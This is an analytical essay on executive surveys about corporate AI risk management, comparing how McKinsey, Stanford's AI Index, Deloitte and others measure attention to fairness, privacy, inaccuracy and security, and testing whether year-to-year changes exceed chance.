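For the first time in a survey of AI as a whole, McKinsey reported these answers alongside the harms that companies had experienced. Of the respondents at companies using AI, 51 percent reported at least one negative consequence in the past year. Inaccuracy was the most common, reported by 30 percent, and 54 percent said their companies were working to mitigate it. Explainability came next, with 14 percent reporting harm and 28 percent mitigating the risk. For cybersecurity, 10 percent reported harm and 51 percent were mitigating the risk. No more than 11 percent reported harm from privacy failures, and no more than 11 percent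 from unfairness, while 38 percent were working on privacy and 21 percent on fairness.

The survey doesn't show whether companies put too much work into cybersecurity and too little into explainability, which Singla and colleagues point out is not among the most commonly mitigated risks. Respondents reported the harms that got through their companies' defences. If companies do a lot of security work and suffer few successful attacks, the work may be succeeding, or the danger may have been small to begin with.

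The harm figure is also a weak measure of unfairness, because companies that never test for bias will tend to report no harm from it. An employee may spot an invented fact by reading a chatbot's answer, but a rejected loan applicant sees only their own rejection, and the bank sees a pattern only if it compares groups.

Singla and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely to report mitigating a risk if their company had suffered from it. That could be because harm prompts companies to act, or because companies that look for problems find them. The first explanation seems likely to matter more for inaccuracy and the second for bias, but the survey cannot separate them.

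### 2026: an estimate from two groups

In 2026 Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed people in 97 countries. They published figures for mitigation but not for relevance, and reported them separately for 92 respondents at high performers and 1,429 at other companies that used AI. They also divided cybersecurity into two risks, attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses and attacks that use it to deceive people.

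It is not certain which number belongs to which risk in their chart. On the likeliest reading, 24 percent of high performers and 19 percent of the others were mitigating fairness risks, and 36 and 33 percent were mitigating privacy risks. Weighting each group by its size gives the overall shares:

- fairness: (92 × 24 + 1,429 × 19) ÷ 1,521 = 19.3 percent
- privacy: (92 × 36 + 1,429 × 33) ÷ 1,521 = 33.2 percent

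These calculations count each respondent equally, without McKinsey's GDP weights. High performers hardly affect the result because they make up only 6 percent of the group. If 33 percent of high performers had reported work on fairness instead of 24 percent, the average would still be below 20 percent. The result depends more on which number is matched to which risk. Other plausible matches put privacy anywhere from 32 to 36 percent, and fairness as high as 24 percent.

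If the 2026 figure for privacy is 33 percent, it fell 5 points from 2025 (z = 2.9, or 2.0 with halved samples). If it is 36 percent, it fell only 2 points, which is well within chance. The safest conclusion is that companies were mitigating both risks at roughly the 2025 level, and that their wider use of AI over the year brought no visible increase.

### What counts as a high performer

From 2020 through 2022, McKinsey counted respondents as high performers if they attributed at least 20 percent of their company's earnings to AI. About 8 percent qualified in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, the threshold was 5 percent, and respondents also had to say that AI had brought their company "significant" value. About 6 percent qualified.

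A company can now qualify with a quarter of the profit share it once needed, yet the group is no larger. One reason is that fewer respondents attribute at least 5 percent of earnings to AI. In 2021, 27 percent did. In 2025, 39 percent attributed any earnings to AI, and most of those put the share below 5 percent, so fewer than one in five would have met that threshold. The requirement of significant value excluded more.

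High performers report more work on AI risks than others do, under both the old and new definitions. Tinkoff and colleagues found them much more likely than others to be mitigating unauthorised actions by AI and attacks on technical weaknesses. Their lead on fairness in 2026 was about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

Tara Balakrishnan, a McKinsey associate partner and co-author of the 2026 report, lists risk management among the practices that sustain the use of AI. The surveys do not show that better controls raise profits, and the 2025 results, like those of 2019, suggest that heavier use of AI could explain both the controls and the profits. Singla and colleagues found that high performers had deployed twice as many uses of AI as other companies and were more likely to report harm from it, particularly over intellectual property and compliance. Alexander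 Sukharevsky, one of the co-authors, suggested that these companies use AI in critical work that needs close monitoring. If so, they adopted ambitious uses of AI first and added controls after those uses exposed them to risk.

The new definition depends more on managers' enthusiasm for their company's AI, because respondents judge for themselves whether its value is "significant". Profit may also pay for the controls, since a company that earns a good part of its profit from AI has the money and a reason to protect it.

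Besides comparing percentages, Singla and colleagues ran a relative weights analysis, which estimates how much each of 31 variables contributes to explaining which companies are high performers, after allowing for overlap between the variables. A defined process for deciding when a person must check a model's output was among the strongest contributors. The method can separate that practice's contribution from that of, say, a clear AI strategy, but it cannot show whether the practice or the profit came first. Showing that would require following the same companies over time to see whether those that added controls went on to earn more from AI than similar ones that did not.

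### Comparisons that hold across years

The 2020, 2021 and 2022 waves are the most comparable because McKinsey used the same ten risks and the same definition of an AI adopter in all three. If a change between them is larger than chance would explain, it probably reflects a change in what respondents thought or did. The 2019 wave is less comparable because McKinsey also asked the risk questions of companies that were only piloting AI.

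The three survey waves on generative AI can be compared with each other, but not with earlier or later ones. A rise between July 2024 and 2025 in the share of companies mitigating inaccuracy could mean that companies did more, or only that McKinsey had gone back to asking about all kinds of AI.

The 2022 and 2025 mitigation figures are comparable enough to show large changes. The 2025 survey counted only companies that used AI regularly as adopters, which may have raised the percentages by excluding some that had only experimented with it. But the base now included many newcomers, which had had less time to build controls, and this would lower the percentages. Neither effect can be measured from the published results. They probably can't explain the 10-point rise for privacy, but they could explain the 4-point rise for fairness. From 2020 to 2025, fairness mitigation rose from 14 to 21 percent,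 with a z of 4.8, or 3.4 with halved samples, which is fairly good evidence of a modest increase.

Figures for high performers are comparable from 2020 to 2022 and from 2025 to 2026, but not between those periods.

Comparing two risks within one wave avoids most of these problems, because the same people answered about both. In 2020, respondents were 2.1 times as likely to report work on privacy as on fairness. The ratio was about 1.4 in 2021, 1.6 in 2022 and 1.8 in 2025. It was about 1.7 in 2026, on the most likely reading of the chart.

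## The survey of AI governance specialists

McKinsey's general survey has not reported both the relevance and the mitigation of risks for AI as a whole since 2022. The AI Trust Maturity Survey, which goes to people who oversee AI at their companies, reports both. In its two waves so far, about a year apart, the share of respondents calling fairness a relevant risk fell from 34 to 30 percent, and the share reporting mitigation fell from 29 to 22 percent. For privacy, relevance fell from 60 to 54 percent and mitigation from 46 to 44 percent. For inaccuracy, relevance rose from 60 to 74 percent and mitigation from 55 to 71 percent.

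The fairness figures fell, but they don't clearly show that companies are paying less attention to fairness. The fall in relevance is small enough to be chance, and the fall in mitigation depends on a first-wave figure for which the AI Index has published two different values.

### The two waves

The first wave had 759 respondents. The second, which ended in January 2026, had about 500. McKinsey dates each wave a year later than Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index report, so the two publishers' "2025" figures come from different waves.

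The Asia-Pacific group has the highest maturity score of any region in both waves. It includes India, but the survey leaves out China.

Maturity is what the survey mainly sets out to measure. McKinsey scores each organisation's responsible AI programme on four levels:

1. The organisation has developed basic practices.
2. It is integrating them into its work.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
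4. It runs a comprehensive programme that tries to anticipate problems.

The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. But in the second wave McKinsey added questions about governing AI agents (systems that take actions on their own), so the two averages aren't based on quite the same questions.

The two publishers also word the answers differently. McKinsey refers to "highly relevant" risks and Stanford HAI to relevant ones. If respondents saw the stronger wording, a manager who thought fairness mattered a little would not have ticked it, and the survey would understate recognition compared with McKinsey's general survey. The descriptions of mitigation differ too. For the first wave, McKinsey wrote that around 55 percent of organisations were "investing in reducing inaccuracy" as part of their plans for responsible AI, while the AI Index's chart has 55 percent "actively" mitigating it. Money budgeted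 for next year would fit McKinsey's description better than the chart's.

### Fifteen risks

The table gives the percentages from Stanford HAI's chart of both waves, with the mitigation gap for each. Unintended system actions and resource misuse were new options in the second wave.

| Risk | Relevant, first wave | Relevant, second wave | Mitigated, first wave | Mitigated, second wave | Gap, first wave | Gap, second wave |
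|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60 | 74 | 55 | 71 | 5 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 66 | 72 | 53 | 61 | 13 | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 63 | 50 | 53 | 13 | 10 |
| Personal/individual privacy | 60 | 54 | 46 | 44 | 14 | 10 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 57 | 51 | 38 | 40 | 19 | 11 |
| Unintended system actions | | 44 | | 29 | | 15 |
| Organisational reputation | 45 | 37 | 31 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
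| Explainability | 40 | 36 | 26 | 23 | 14 | 13 |
| Equity and fairness | 34 | 30 | 29 | 22 | 5 | 8 |
| Resource misuse | | 27 | | 18 | | 9 |
| Workforce displacement | 20 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Environmental impact | 16 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| National security | 11 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Physical safety | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Political stability | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In the second wave, mitigation lagged most for unintended system actions (a gap of 15 points) and explainability (13). The gap was 11 points for both intellectual property and cybersecurity, and 10 for both privacy and compliance. McKinsey singles out intellectual property and privacy as the risks where mitigation lags most, but that description fits the first wave better, when intellectual property had the widest gap.

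The gap narrowed for eleven of the thirteen risks that appeared in both waves, but not always because more respondents reported mitigation. For privacy, the gap shrank from 14 points to 10 because recognition fell faster than mitigation, which fell slightly. The same thing happened to privacy in the general survey between 2019 and 2020.

A gap can also be small because few respondents recognise the risk, even when follow-through is weak. In the second wave, the gap for fairness was smaller than the gap for privacy, at 8 points against 10. But for every 100 respondents who called a risk relevant, the number who reported mitigating it was 96 for inaccuracy, 81 for privacy, 73 for fairness and 64 for explainability.

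#### Two versions of the first wave

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index give different first-wave mitigation figures for three risks, although the figures come from the same answers by the same people. In the 2025 edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) gives 26 percent for fairness, 31 percent for explainability and 29 percent for reputation. The same chapter in the 2026 edition gives 29, 26 and 31 percent, respectively. The same three numbers appear under different labels, which suggests a charting error in one edition or a correction in the other.

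The 2026 chart shows that 9 percent of first-wave respondents were mitigating physical safety risks and only 6 percent considered them relevant. If both numbers are right, some respondents reported mitigating a risk they did not call relevant, which McKinsey has never said was possible. Reuel, however, wrote that in every category fewer organisations were mitigating the risk than recognised it. One of the two editions must be wrong about physical safety, and a labelling error in the later chart seems more likely than companies reducing a risk they considered irrelevant. That makes Reuel's 26 percent for fairness somewhat more credible, but does not settle the matter.

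By her figures, mitigation of fairness risks fell by 4 points rather than 7, and the gap stayed at 8 points. Mitigation of explainability risks fell further, from 31 to 23 percent, and the gap grew from 9 points to 13.

The 2025 edition also gives inconsistent figures. Its list of highlights shows 64 percent of respondents concerned about inaccuracy and 60 percent about cybersecurity, while its chart shows 60 percent for inaccuracy and 66 percent for cybersecurity. The rise in concern about inaccuracy is large by either figure.

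#### Specialists and general managers

In the second wave of the specialist survey, 22 percent of respondents reported fairness work, compared with 21 percent in McKinsey's mid-2025 general survey. The two surveys were also within 2 points of each other on intellectual property and on unintended actions by AI. If the fairness figure in the general survey were low because other managers didn't know about their companies' fairness work, specialists would have reported noticeably more of it.

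Specialists reported more work than respondents to the general survey on inaccuracy (71 percent against 54), cybersecurity (61 against 51) and privacy (44 against 38), and less on explainability (23 against 28). The samples contain different companies, so these comparisons are rough, but they give no sign that the general survey misses much work on fairness. The risks also rank in the same order in both surveys, and about twice as many specialists reported work on privacy as on fairness.

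### The incident figures

The survey asks whether the organisation had an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which covers harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, and breaches of legal rights. About 8 percent said yes in each wave. In the 2025 general survey, 51 percent reported at least one negative consequence from AI. The figures differ partly because a wrong answer that a customer complains about is a negative consequence but rarely an incident under the OECD's definition.

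Only about 40 organisations, or 8 percent of about 500, could describe their incidents or rate how they had handled them. The published percentages fit exactly 38 respondents to these questions in the second wave and 64 in the first.

| How the organisation rated its response | First wave (64) | Second wave (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 18 (28%) | 7 (18%) |
| Good | 25 (39%) | 9 (24%) |
| Satisfactory | 12 (19%) | 12 (32%) |
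| Needs improvement | 8 (13%) | 8 (21%) |
| Insufficient | 1 (2%) | 2 (5%) |

Stanford HAI reports that 18 organisations, or 28 percent, rated their response as excellent in the first wave, and 7, or 18 percent, did in the second. Three more "excellent" ratings in the second wave would have raised its share to 26 percent, close to the first wave's. A difference as large as the reported one would arise by chance about one time in four.

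The combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings is better evidence of a drop in confidence. It fell from 67 percent (43 of 64 organisations) to 42 percent (16 of 38), and a drop that large would occur by chance only about once in 75 times, so confidence may well have fallen. McKinsey reports that almost 60 percent gave "satisfactory or negative" ratings, but 12 of those 22 organisations called their response satisfactory. If those 12 count as content, the share of content organisations fell from 86 to 74 percent, which chance could easily explain.

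The two publishers also differ on the trend in incidents. McKinsey calls it "stable", which is a better description than the increase Stanford HAI reports. Stanford HAI relies on the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents, which rose from 30 to 50 percent, but 19 organisations gave that answer in each wave. The percentage rose because fewer organisations reported one or two incidents (27, then 11), while the share reporting ten or more fell. If each range is counted at its midpoint and "ten or more" as ten, affected organisations averaged about four incidents in both waves.

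These figures don't identify which incidents involved bias or personal data, so they can't show whether the organisations that cut back on fairness suffered as a result.

### Who is in charge, and which rules they cite

Companies differ widely on who is responsible for AI governance. In the second wave the most common answers were:

- information security, 21 percent (unchanged);
- risk and compliance, 19 percent (up from 13);
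- roles created specifically for AI governance, 17 percent (up from 14);
- data and analytics, 13 percent (down from 17);
- engineering, 8 percent (down from 10).

Legal departments were in charge at 6 percent of organisations, and internal audit or ethics teams at 5 percent. Another 5 percent had nobody in charge, down from 9 percent.

Seventeen percent of organisations named dedicated AI governance roles, up 3 percentage points, while the share naming risk and compliance departments rose by twice as much. Stanford HAI describes a shift from data teams to dedicated governance roles, and its list of highlights mistakenly gives the 17 percent as the growth in those roles.

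At about a fifth of organisations, the department that governs AI already handles personal data, since the survey's full label for the information security option is "cyber/fraud/privacy". The closest equivalent for fairness may be the ethics and audit teams, which govern AI at 5 percent of organisations. This difference may partly explain why privacy ranks higher than fairness, though the published results don't show whether companies that assign AI governance to different departments work on different risks.

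In McKinsey's survey, companies that made a dedicated role or an audit and ethics team responsible for AI governance had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for companies where no one was responsible. Some of that difference is built into the measure, because having someone in charge is itself part of a mature programme.

When asked which regulations influence their decisions about responsible AI, respondents in both waves most often cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law. This also suggests that they pay attention to privacy.

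| Regulation or standard | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65 | 60 |
| EU AI Act | 41 | 43 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems | not offered | 36 |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | not offered | 33 |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19 | 21 |
| OECD AI Principles | 21 | 16 |
| None | 17 | 12 |

No law on the list is devoted to discrimination, although the EU AI Act and the NIST framework both deal with bias among many other things. For a company that organises its AI work around the rules it must obey, the most influential one is about personal data.

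In the first wave, the US executive order meant President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Yet slightly more respondents cited an executive order at the end of 2025 than in the first wave. They may have meant one of Trump's orders or ticked an item that sounded familiar, but the chart doesn't show which.

#### More policies, much the same benefits

The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent. Stanford HAI also reports that more organisations now credit their policies with improving business operations (36 percent, up from 32) and customer trust (30 percent, up from 26). Those percentages include organisations with no policy, so they rose because more organisations have one. Among organisations with a policy, the share reporting better operations fell from 42 percent to about 40, the share reporting more customer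 trust stayed at about 34, and the share reporting fewer incidents rose from 22 percent to about 28.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, up from 51 percent, and 48 percent named limited budgets. Only 14 percent named a lack of support from executives. Similarly, in the 2021 general survey, limited capacity was the most common reason for not addressing relevant risks.

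### Why fewer specialists chose fairness

The same two-proportion test as before shows how large a difference there is to explain. It assumes 500 respondents in the second wave. The last column halves both samples as a precaution.

| Answer | First to second wave | z, full samples | z, halved samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, relevant | 34 to 30 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fairness, mitigated (2026 edition) | 29 to 22 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
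| Fairness, mitigated (2025 edition) | 26 to 22 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Privacy, relevant | 60 to 54 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Privacy, mitigated | 46 to 44 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reputation, relevant | 45 to 37 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Inaccuracy, relevant | 60 to 74 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Inaccuracy, mitigated | 55 to 71 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Only the rise in the relevance of inaccuracy is beyond reasonable doubt. Chance alone would produce a change in the relevance of fairness at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The fall in mitigation is significant on the 2026 edition's figures, though borderline if the sample sizes are halved, and it is not significant on the 2025 edition's figures. It is quite possible that companies' attention to fairness did not change at all. If it did, there are four possible explanations.

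#### Two new answer options

First-wave respondents called an average of 4.85 of the thirteen listed risks relevant. The second wave added two options to the list, and respondents selected an average of 4.70 of the original thirteen and 0.71 of the new ones. A longer list may lead respondents to select fewer of the original items, but if the new options had only replaced original ones, the original average would have fallen by about 0.7 rather than 0.15. For mitigation, the average for the original thirteen rose from 3.60 to 3.74.

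The new options could still have drawn people away from fairness in particular. A manager worried about an AI agent that rejects job applicants for bad reasons might have ticked fairness in the first wave and unintended system actions in the second. I expect few such cases, since most worries about agents concern deleted files or unauthorised payments, but the totals can't rule them out. McKinsey could test this by showing half of the next sample the old list of options.

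#### Attention moving to accuracy and security

The relevance of inaccuracy and cybersecurity rose by a combined 20 points, while that of the other eleven risks fell by a combined 35 points, about a tenth of their total. If each of the eleven had lost a tenth, the second-wave figures would have been 54 percent for privacy, 51 for intellectual property, 36 for explainability and 31 for fairness. The actual figures were the same except for fairness, which was at 30. Reputation fell further, by 8 points, and compliance did not fall. Fairness lost about the same share of its relevance as the eleven risks did overall, so its drop needs no separate explanation.

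The growing use of AI agents is a plausible reason for the shift. An agent that acts on a wrong answer does more damage than a chatbot that gives one, and an agent with access to company systems is a target for attackers. Sixty-two percent of second-wave respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale.

Mitigation is harder to fit into this account. Excluding inaccuracy and cybersecurity, the other eleven risks together lost only 10 points of mitigation. Fairness accounts for 7 of those points in the 2026 edition's figures, while explainability had the largest drop in Reuel's, at 8 points. In either case, mitigation of the two risks combined fell from at least 55 points to 45, while work on compliance and intellectual property grew slightly. The same technical staff often test a model for bias and explain its decisions, so a company that moved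 them to checking accuracy would do less of both.

#### A different sample

McKinsey surveyed about a third fewer respondents in the second wave and described them by their role in overseeing AI rather than by profession. As in the general survey, apparent changes in what companies do may reflect changes in who answered.

The answers about who owns governance fit that possibility. The share of respondents naming data and engineering departments fell 6 points between the waves, and the share naming risk and compliance departments rose 6 points. Companies may have moved the job, but a sample with fewer data scientists and more risk officers would produce the same result if people tend to name their own department. Risk officers may well also think of compliance and security before biased training data.

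A change of sample could also have raised the maturity scores and the share of organisations with policies, since people whose job is AI governance tend to work at companies that practise it. Such a change would normally raise the fairness figures too. For it to explain the fall in those figures, the new respondents would have to be better at governance overall but less interested in fairness. That is possible, but it would require more than a change in seniority or expertise.

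#### Politics in the United States

The timing fits, because between the two waves President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and told federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The United States also declined to sign the declaration on inclusive AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, a decision that Stanford HAI links to a more deregulatory approach. The survey's category is called "equity and fairness", and by then some American companies preferred to avoid the word "equity". A manager whose company still ran all its bias tests could therefore have left the category unticked.

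American companies' answers would have had to change a great deal to account for the overall declines. Suppose that a quarter of the respondents in each wave worked at American companies and that everyone else answered as before. To lower the overall relevance figure by 4 points, the American figure would have had to fall by 16. To lower mitigation by 7 points, it would have had to fall by 28, from 29 percent to 1 percent. With the smaller 4-point fall in mitigation, the American figure would again have had to fall by 16 points, which is drastic but imaginable.

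Many organisations in the North American group may have worked outside the United States. For the first wave, McKinsey gave the United States a maturity score of 2.4, while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1. Assuming the two publishers calculated the scores in the same way, organisations outside the United States would make up half of the group if they averaged 1.8.

Other evidence is mixed. North America's maturity score rose by only 0.1 between the waves, the smallest rise of any region. This is consistent with cooling American interest, though the score covers much more than fairness. The general survey of mid-2025, six months into the new administration, found slightly more companies working on fairness than in 2022. According to Reuel, a separate survey of 1,500 large companies by Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture found that concern about discrimination rose from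 29 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in early 2025. That survey closed in February, too soon to show the effect of a policy change in Washington.

McKinsey and the AI Index publish maturity scores by region, but they don't break down the answers on fairness that way. If the fall were concentrated in North America, politics would become the leading explanation. If it were as large in Europe and Asia, the general move towards accuracy and security would be enough to explain it.

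## What other executive surveys report

Most of the figures so far come from McKinsey, alone or with Stanford's AI Index. Other consultancies, a technology company and an insurance broker have also asked executives about AI risks. When their surveys include both privacy and fairness, privacy ranks higher, as it does in McKinsey's, but the percentages vary widely. Deloitte reported that 95 percent of the executives it surveyed in late 2019 had concerns about the ethical risks of AI. In McKinsey's spring 2019 survey, 26 percent called fairness a relevant risk.

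### Six surveys and their questions

*Responsible AI in the Global Context*, by researchers at Stanford and Accenture, is the fullest account of any of these surveys and includes the whole questionnaire. Deloitte's *Thriving in the era of pervasive AI* covers the 2019 survey, and its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* gives the exact question it asked in 2025. Journalists covered three more surveys without printing the questions: one by Deloitte and the US Chamber of Commerce (BigDATAwire, 2021), a quarterly poll by the consultancy KPMG (Cybersecurity Dive), and one by the insurance broker Gallagher (*AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag*, 2026).

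| Survey and sample | Question | Fairness, or the nearest option | Privacy, or the nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, October–December 2019; 2,737 executives at AI adopters in nine countries | Rate each concern from "minimal" to "extreme" (share answering "major" or "extreme") | "Ethics issues": 53%, joint seventh of 11 | "Consequences of using personal data without consent": 57%, joint third |
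| Deloitte and US Chamber of Commerce, 2021; 250 people | Concerns about the adoption of AI (exact wording not given) | Algorithmic bias: about two-thirds, the highest share reported | No figure given |
| Stanford and Accenture, February–March 2024; 1,000 organisations with revenue of $500 million or more | Which risks "are relevant to your current and future AI models/systems" (tick all that apply) | "Diversity & Non-discrimination risks": 29%, seventh at best of 13 | "Privacy & Data Governance risks": 51%, first |
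| Deloitte, August–September 2025; 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | Which risks "related to AI tools / applications is your organization most concerned about" | No such option | "Data privacy and/or security": 73%, first of five |
| Gallagher, published February 2026; over 1,200 businesses | Top perceived threats (exact wording not given) | Not in the top three | Data protection and privacy violations: 55%, third |
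| KPMG, early 2026; senior leaders at large companies | Worries about AI tools (exact wording not given) | No figure given | Cybersecurity and privacy together: about 75% |

### The Stanford and Accenture survey

The Stanford and Accenture researchers asked nearly the same question as McKinsey. In early 2024, 29 percent of their respondents called fairness relevant, compared with 30 percent in McKinsey's 2022 survey. For privacy, the figures were 51 percent and 40 percent. Both of the Stanford and Accenture options were broader than McKinsey's. The privacy option included data governance and gave data leakage as an example, which some managers would count as a security problem. The fairness option mentioned toxicity, so a company worried about a chatbot insulting its customers could select it without having discrimination in mind.

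The sample leans towards companies that worry about AI. The researchers ended the questionnaire early for anyone who saw no relevant risk and also expected no AI regulation or legal liability in the next five years. If that rule removed one company in ten, including those companies would lower the share calling fairness relevant from 29 to 26 percent. The researchers also excluded executives who had no insight into their company's decisions on responsible AI.

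Stanford HAI charts five of the risks by region, and fairness had the lowest share in each one, at 34 percent in Europe, 31 percent in Asia and 20 percent in North America. The share for privacy was also lowest in North America, at 42 percent, compared with 56 percent in Europe and 55 percent in Asia.

The survey closed ten months before President Trump's second term began, so politics since then cannot be the whole reason for low American interest in fairness. The result also weakens the political explanation for why fewer of the specialists McKinsey surveyed chose fairness. For that explanation to hold, the share of American respondents choosing it must have fallen by at least 16 points. If that share started near 20 percent, hardly any of them would still have been choosing fairness.

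The researchers measured action more strictly than McKinsey does. For each risk that a respondent called relevant, they listed specific measures and asked how far the company had got with each one, on a five-step scale from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". Only the top step counted towards a company's score, and it meant that the company required the measure for all its relevant AI systems. The fairness list had five measures:

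- collecting data that represent the expected users;
- opening methods and data sources to outside scrutiny;
- involving a diverse group of people in development or review;
- comparing the system's performance across demographic groups;
- using technical methods to reduce bias during development.

Respondents saw this list only if they had called fairness relevant. If a bank routinely tests its models for bias, and its manager therefore no longer thinks of bias as a risk, that testing would not appear in the results.

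The list had six measures for privacy and data governance. Among the 51 percent of respondents who called the risk relevant, 90 percent worked at companies that had fully adopted at least one measure, and fewer than 0.6 percent at companies that had fully adopted all six. The average was 2.2. Of everyone surveyed, about 46 percent worked at companies with at least one measure fully in place, and at most 0.3 percent at companies with all six. McKinsey's question could count a company with one measure or with all six as mitigating the risk.

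Few of the six measures are about privacy, though. The questionnaire presents them as steps to ensure data quality, such as checking that data are complete and recording where they came from. One concerns legal compliance and consent. Another, checking that the data represent the people the system will be used on, does more for fairness than for privacy.

### Deloitte's 95 percent and McKinsey's 26 percent

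Everyone Deloitte surveyed in 2019 worked at a company that had adopted AI and had either expert knowledge of the technology or some influence over its use. Seventy percent were top executives, and 40 percent were in the United States. The 95 percent figure comes from a press release, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise, Third Edition* (2020), and is not in the full report.

Deloitte did not publish the question behind its 95 percent figure. The figure may come from a question about the single biggest ethical risk of AI, to which a quarter of respondents answered safety. If 95 percent named a risk and the rest named none, Deloitte could accurately report that 95 percent had concerns. But almost anyone asked for their biggest worry will name one.

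Deloitte counted ethical concern in other ways too, and the share fell as the standard rose.

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Deloitte, late 2019: any concern about ethical risks | 95% |
| Deloitte, late 2019: at least two ethics-related concerns rated "major" or "extreme" | 57% |
| Deloitte, late 2019: "ethics issues" rated "major" or "extreme" | 53% |
| Deloitte, an earlier survey: ethical risks among the top three concerns | about a third |
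| McKinsey, spring 2019: equity and fairness a relevant risk | 26% |

The first three rows describe the same 2,737 people, so the fall from 95 to 53 percent comes entirely from what Deloitte asked and how it counted the answers. "Ethics" is also a much wider category than fairness. According to Deloitte's *Conquering AI risks*, the category behind the 57 percent covered data privacy, fairness, bias and job losses. An executive who worried about customers' data and job losses but not about bias would count towards the 57 percent.

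Deloitte's 53 percent is 27 points higher than McKinsey's 26 percent. The wider category explains some of the difference, and the sample may explain more. Over half of Deloitte's respondents worked at companies that had spent more than $20 million on AI in the past year, while McKinsey's included people whose companies had only run pilots.

The question format probably affected the results as well. Deloitte's respondents rated every item, while McKinsey's picked out the risks that applied. Managers can skip items on a tick list, but on a rating scale they have to form a view of each one, and they can easily call a concern "major". All 11 of Deloitte's concerns scored between 52 and 62 percent, while McKinsey's ten risks ranged from 7 to 62. Cybersecurity came top in both surveys with 62 percent, so the results differ mainly for the risks lower down. Job losses, for example, scored 53 percent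 with Deloitte and 35 with McKinsey.

Ratings therefore show little of the difference between privacy and fairness. Deloitte found a 4-point gap between the misuse of personal data and ethics issues, while McKinsey found a 19-point gap between privacy and fairness. Deloitte's gap is larger than chance would normally produce in a sample that size, but it is a weak basis for ranking the two.

Deloitte also compared concern with preparedness. For ethics issues, 38 percent of respondents rated their company "fully prepared", 15 points fewer than the share with major or extreme concerns. This difference measures something other than McKinsey's mitigation gap. Fully prepared companies have less reason to worry, so the two groups may barely overlap, and the difference doesn't show how many worried companies were unprepared.

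#### Naming a specific action

Deloitte asked about particular activities, including "ensuring that our AI vendors provide unbiased systems". It published the results separately for beginner, intermediate and experienced companies, and weighting the three groups by size gives about 33 percent overall. In McKinsey's survey the same year, 13 percent reported mitigating fairness risks.

The surveys differ in their questions as well as their samples. A manager may remember a clause in a supplier's contract when the question describes it, but forget it when the question is about "equity and fairness" in general. Gallagher also seems to have asked about particular steps, and 43 to 56 percent of its respondents reported each one, well above McKinsey's figures for fairness or privacy.

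Half of Deloitte's respondents bought more of their AI than they built. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, 88 percent agreed that the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build on), rather than the companies using them, would be responsible for mitigating the risks. Managers who believe this may sincerely call fairness a relevant risk and still leave the supplier to reduce it.

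#### Rank and strength of concern

In an earlier survey, Deloitte instead asked executives for their top three concerns about AI. About a third included ethical risks. Among companies just starting with AI, a quarter put ethical risks in the top three and nearly six in ten put cybersecurity there. Among companies that had built 11 or more AI systems, the two shares were almost equal.

In the 2019 ratings, by contrast, concern about ethics was highest at companies of medium maturity and lower among both beginners and the most advanced. Both results can be true, because a top-three list only shows how concerns rank against each other. Ethics can move up the list because executives have stopped worrying about hackers, even if they worry about ethics no more than before. With ratings, every concern can rise or fall together.

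Many companies planned to spend more on AI despite strong concern about its risks. In the 2019 survey, 56 percent agreed that their company was slowing its adoption of AI because of emerging risks, while 71 percent expected to invest more in AI the next year. At least 27 percent must have given both answers. This overlap suggests that "slowing" often meant something mild, though a company can spend more and still adopt AI more slowly than it had planned.

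### Missing and merged options

Deloitte's 2025 survey did not offer fairness as an answer, so its results don't show how many respondents were concerned about it. The survey listed five risks: data privacy and/or security (73 percent), legal, intellectual property or regulatory compliance (50 percent), governance and oversight (46 percent), model quality, consistency and explainability (46 percent), and workforce impact (30 percent). A manager worried about a biased hiring tool could have chosen compliance, governance or model quality. "Other and no concerns" received 0 percent, but respondents rarely write in an answer when a listed one nearly fits.

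The percentages in Deloitte's survey add up to 245, so the average respondent chose two or three of the five risks listed. With so few options, each risk was likely to get a high percentage. The Stanford and Accenture survey listed 13 risks, and respondents in most regions chose between four and five on average, about a third of the list, compared with half in Deloitte's survey.

Merging two risks into one option also raises the score. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, 51 percent ticked privacy and 47 percent ticked security. If the two choices were unrelated, 74 percent would have ticked at least one of them:

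1 − (0.49 × 0.53) = 0.74

If the same people tended to choose both privacy and security, the share choosing at least one would be lower. Deloitte's combined option scored 73 percent and KPMG's about 75, so those results are compatible with roughly half of executives worrying about privacy. The combined options also don't distinguish a manager who fears that hackers will steal product designs from one who fears that the company is training a model on customers' messages without permission.

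In the same KPMG survey, 91 percent of respondents named "data security, privacy, and risk concerns" as the top factor in their AI strategy for the next six months. The high figure is unsurprising, since nearly any worry about AI is a "risk concern".

IBM also combined several ideas in one question. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 IT decision makers in the United States for IBM's *Scaling AI, Not Risks* in October 2020. Seventy-six percent said it was critically or very important to their business to trust that AI's output was "fair, safe and reliable". A respondent who cared only about reliability would presumably agree. Four months earlier, 24 percent of McKinsey's respondents had called fairness a relevant risk.

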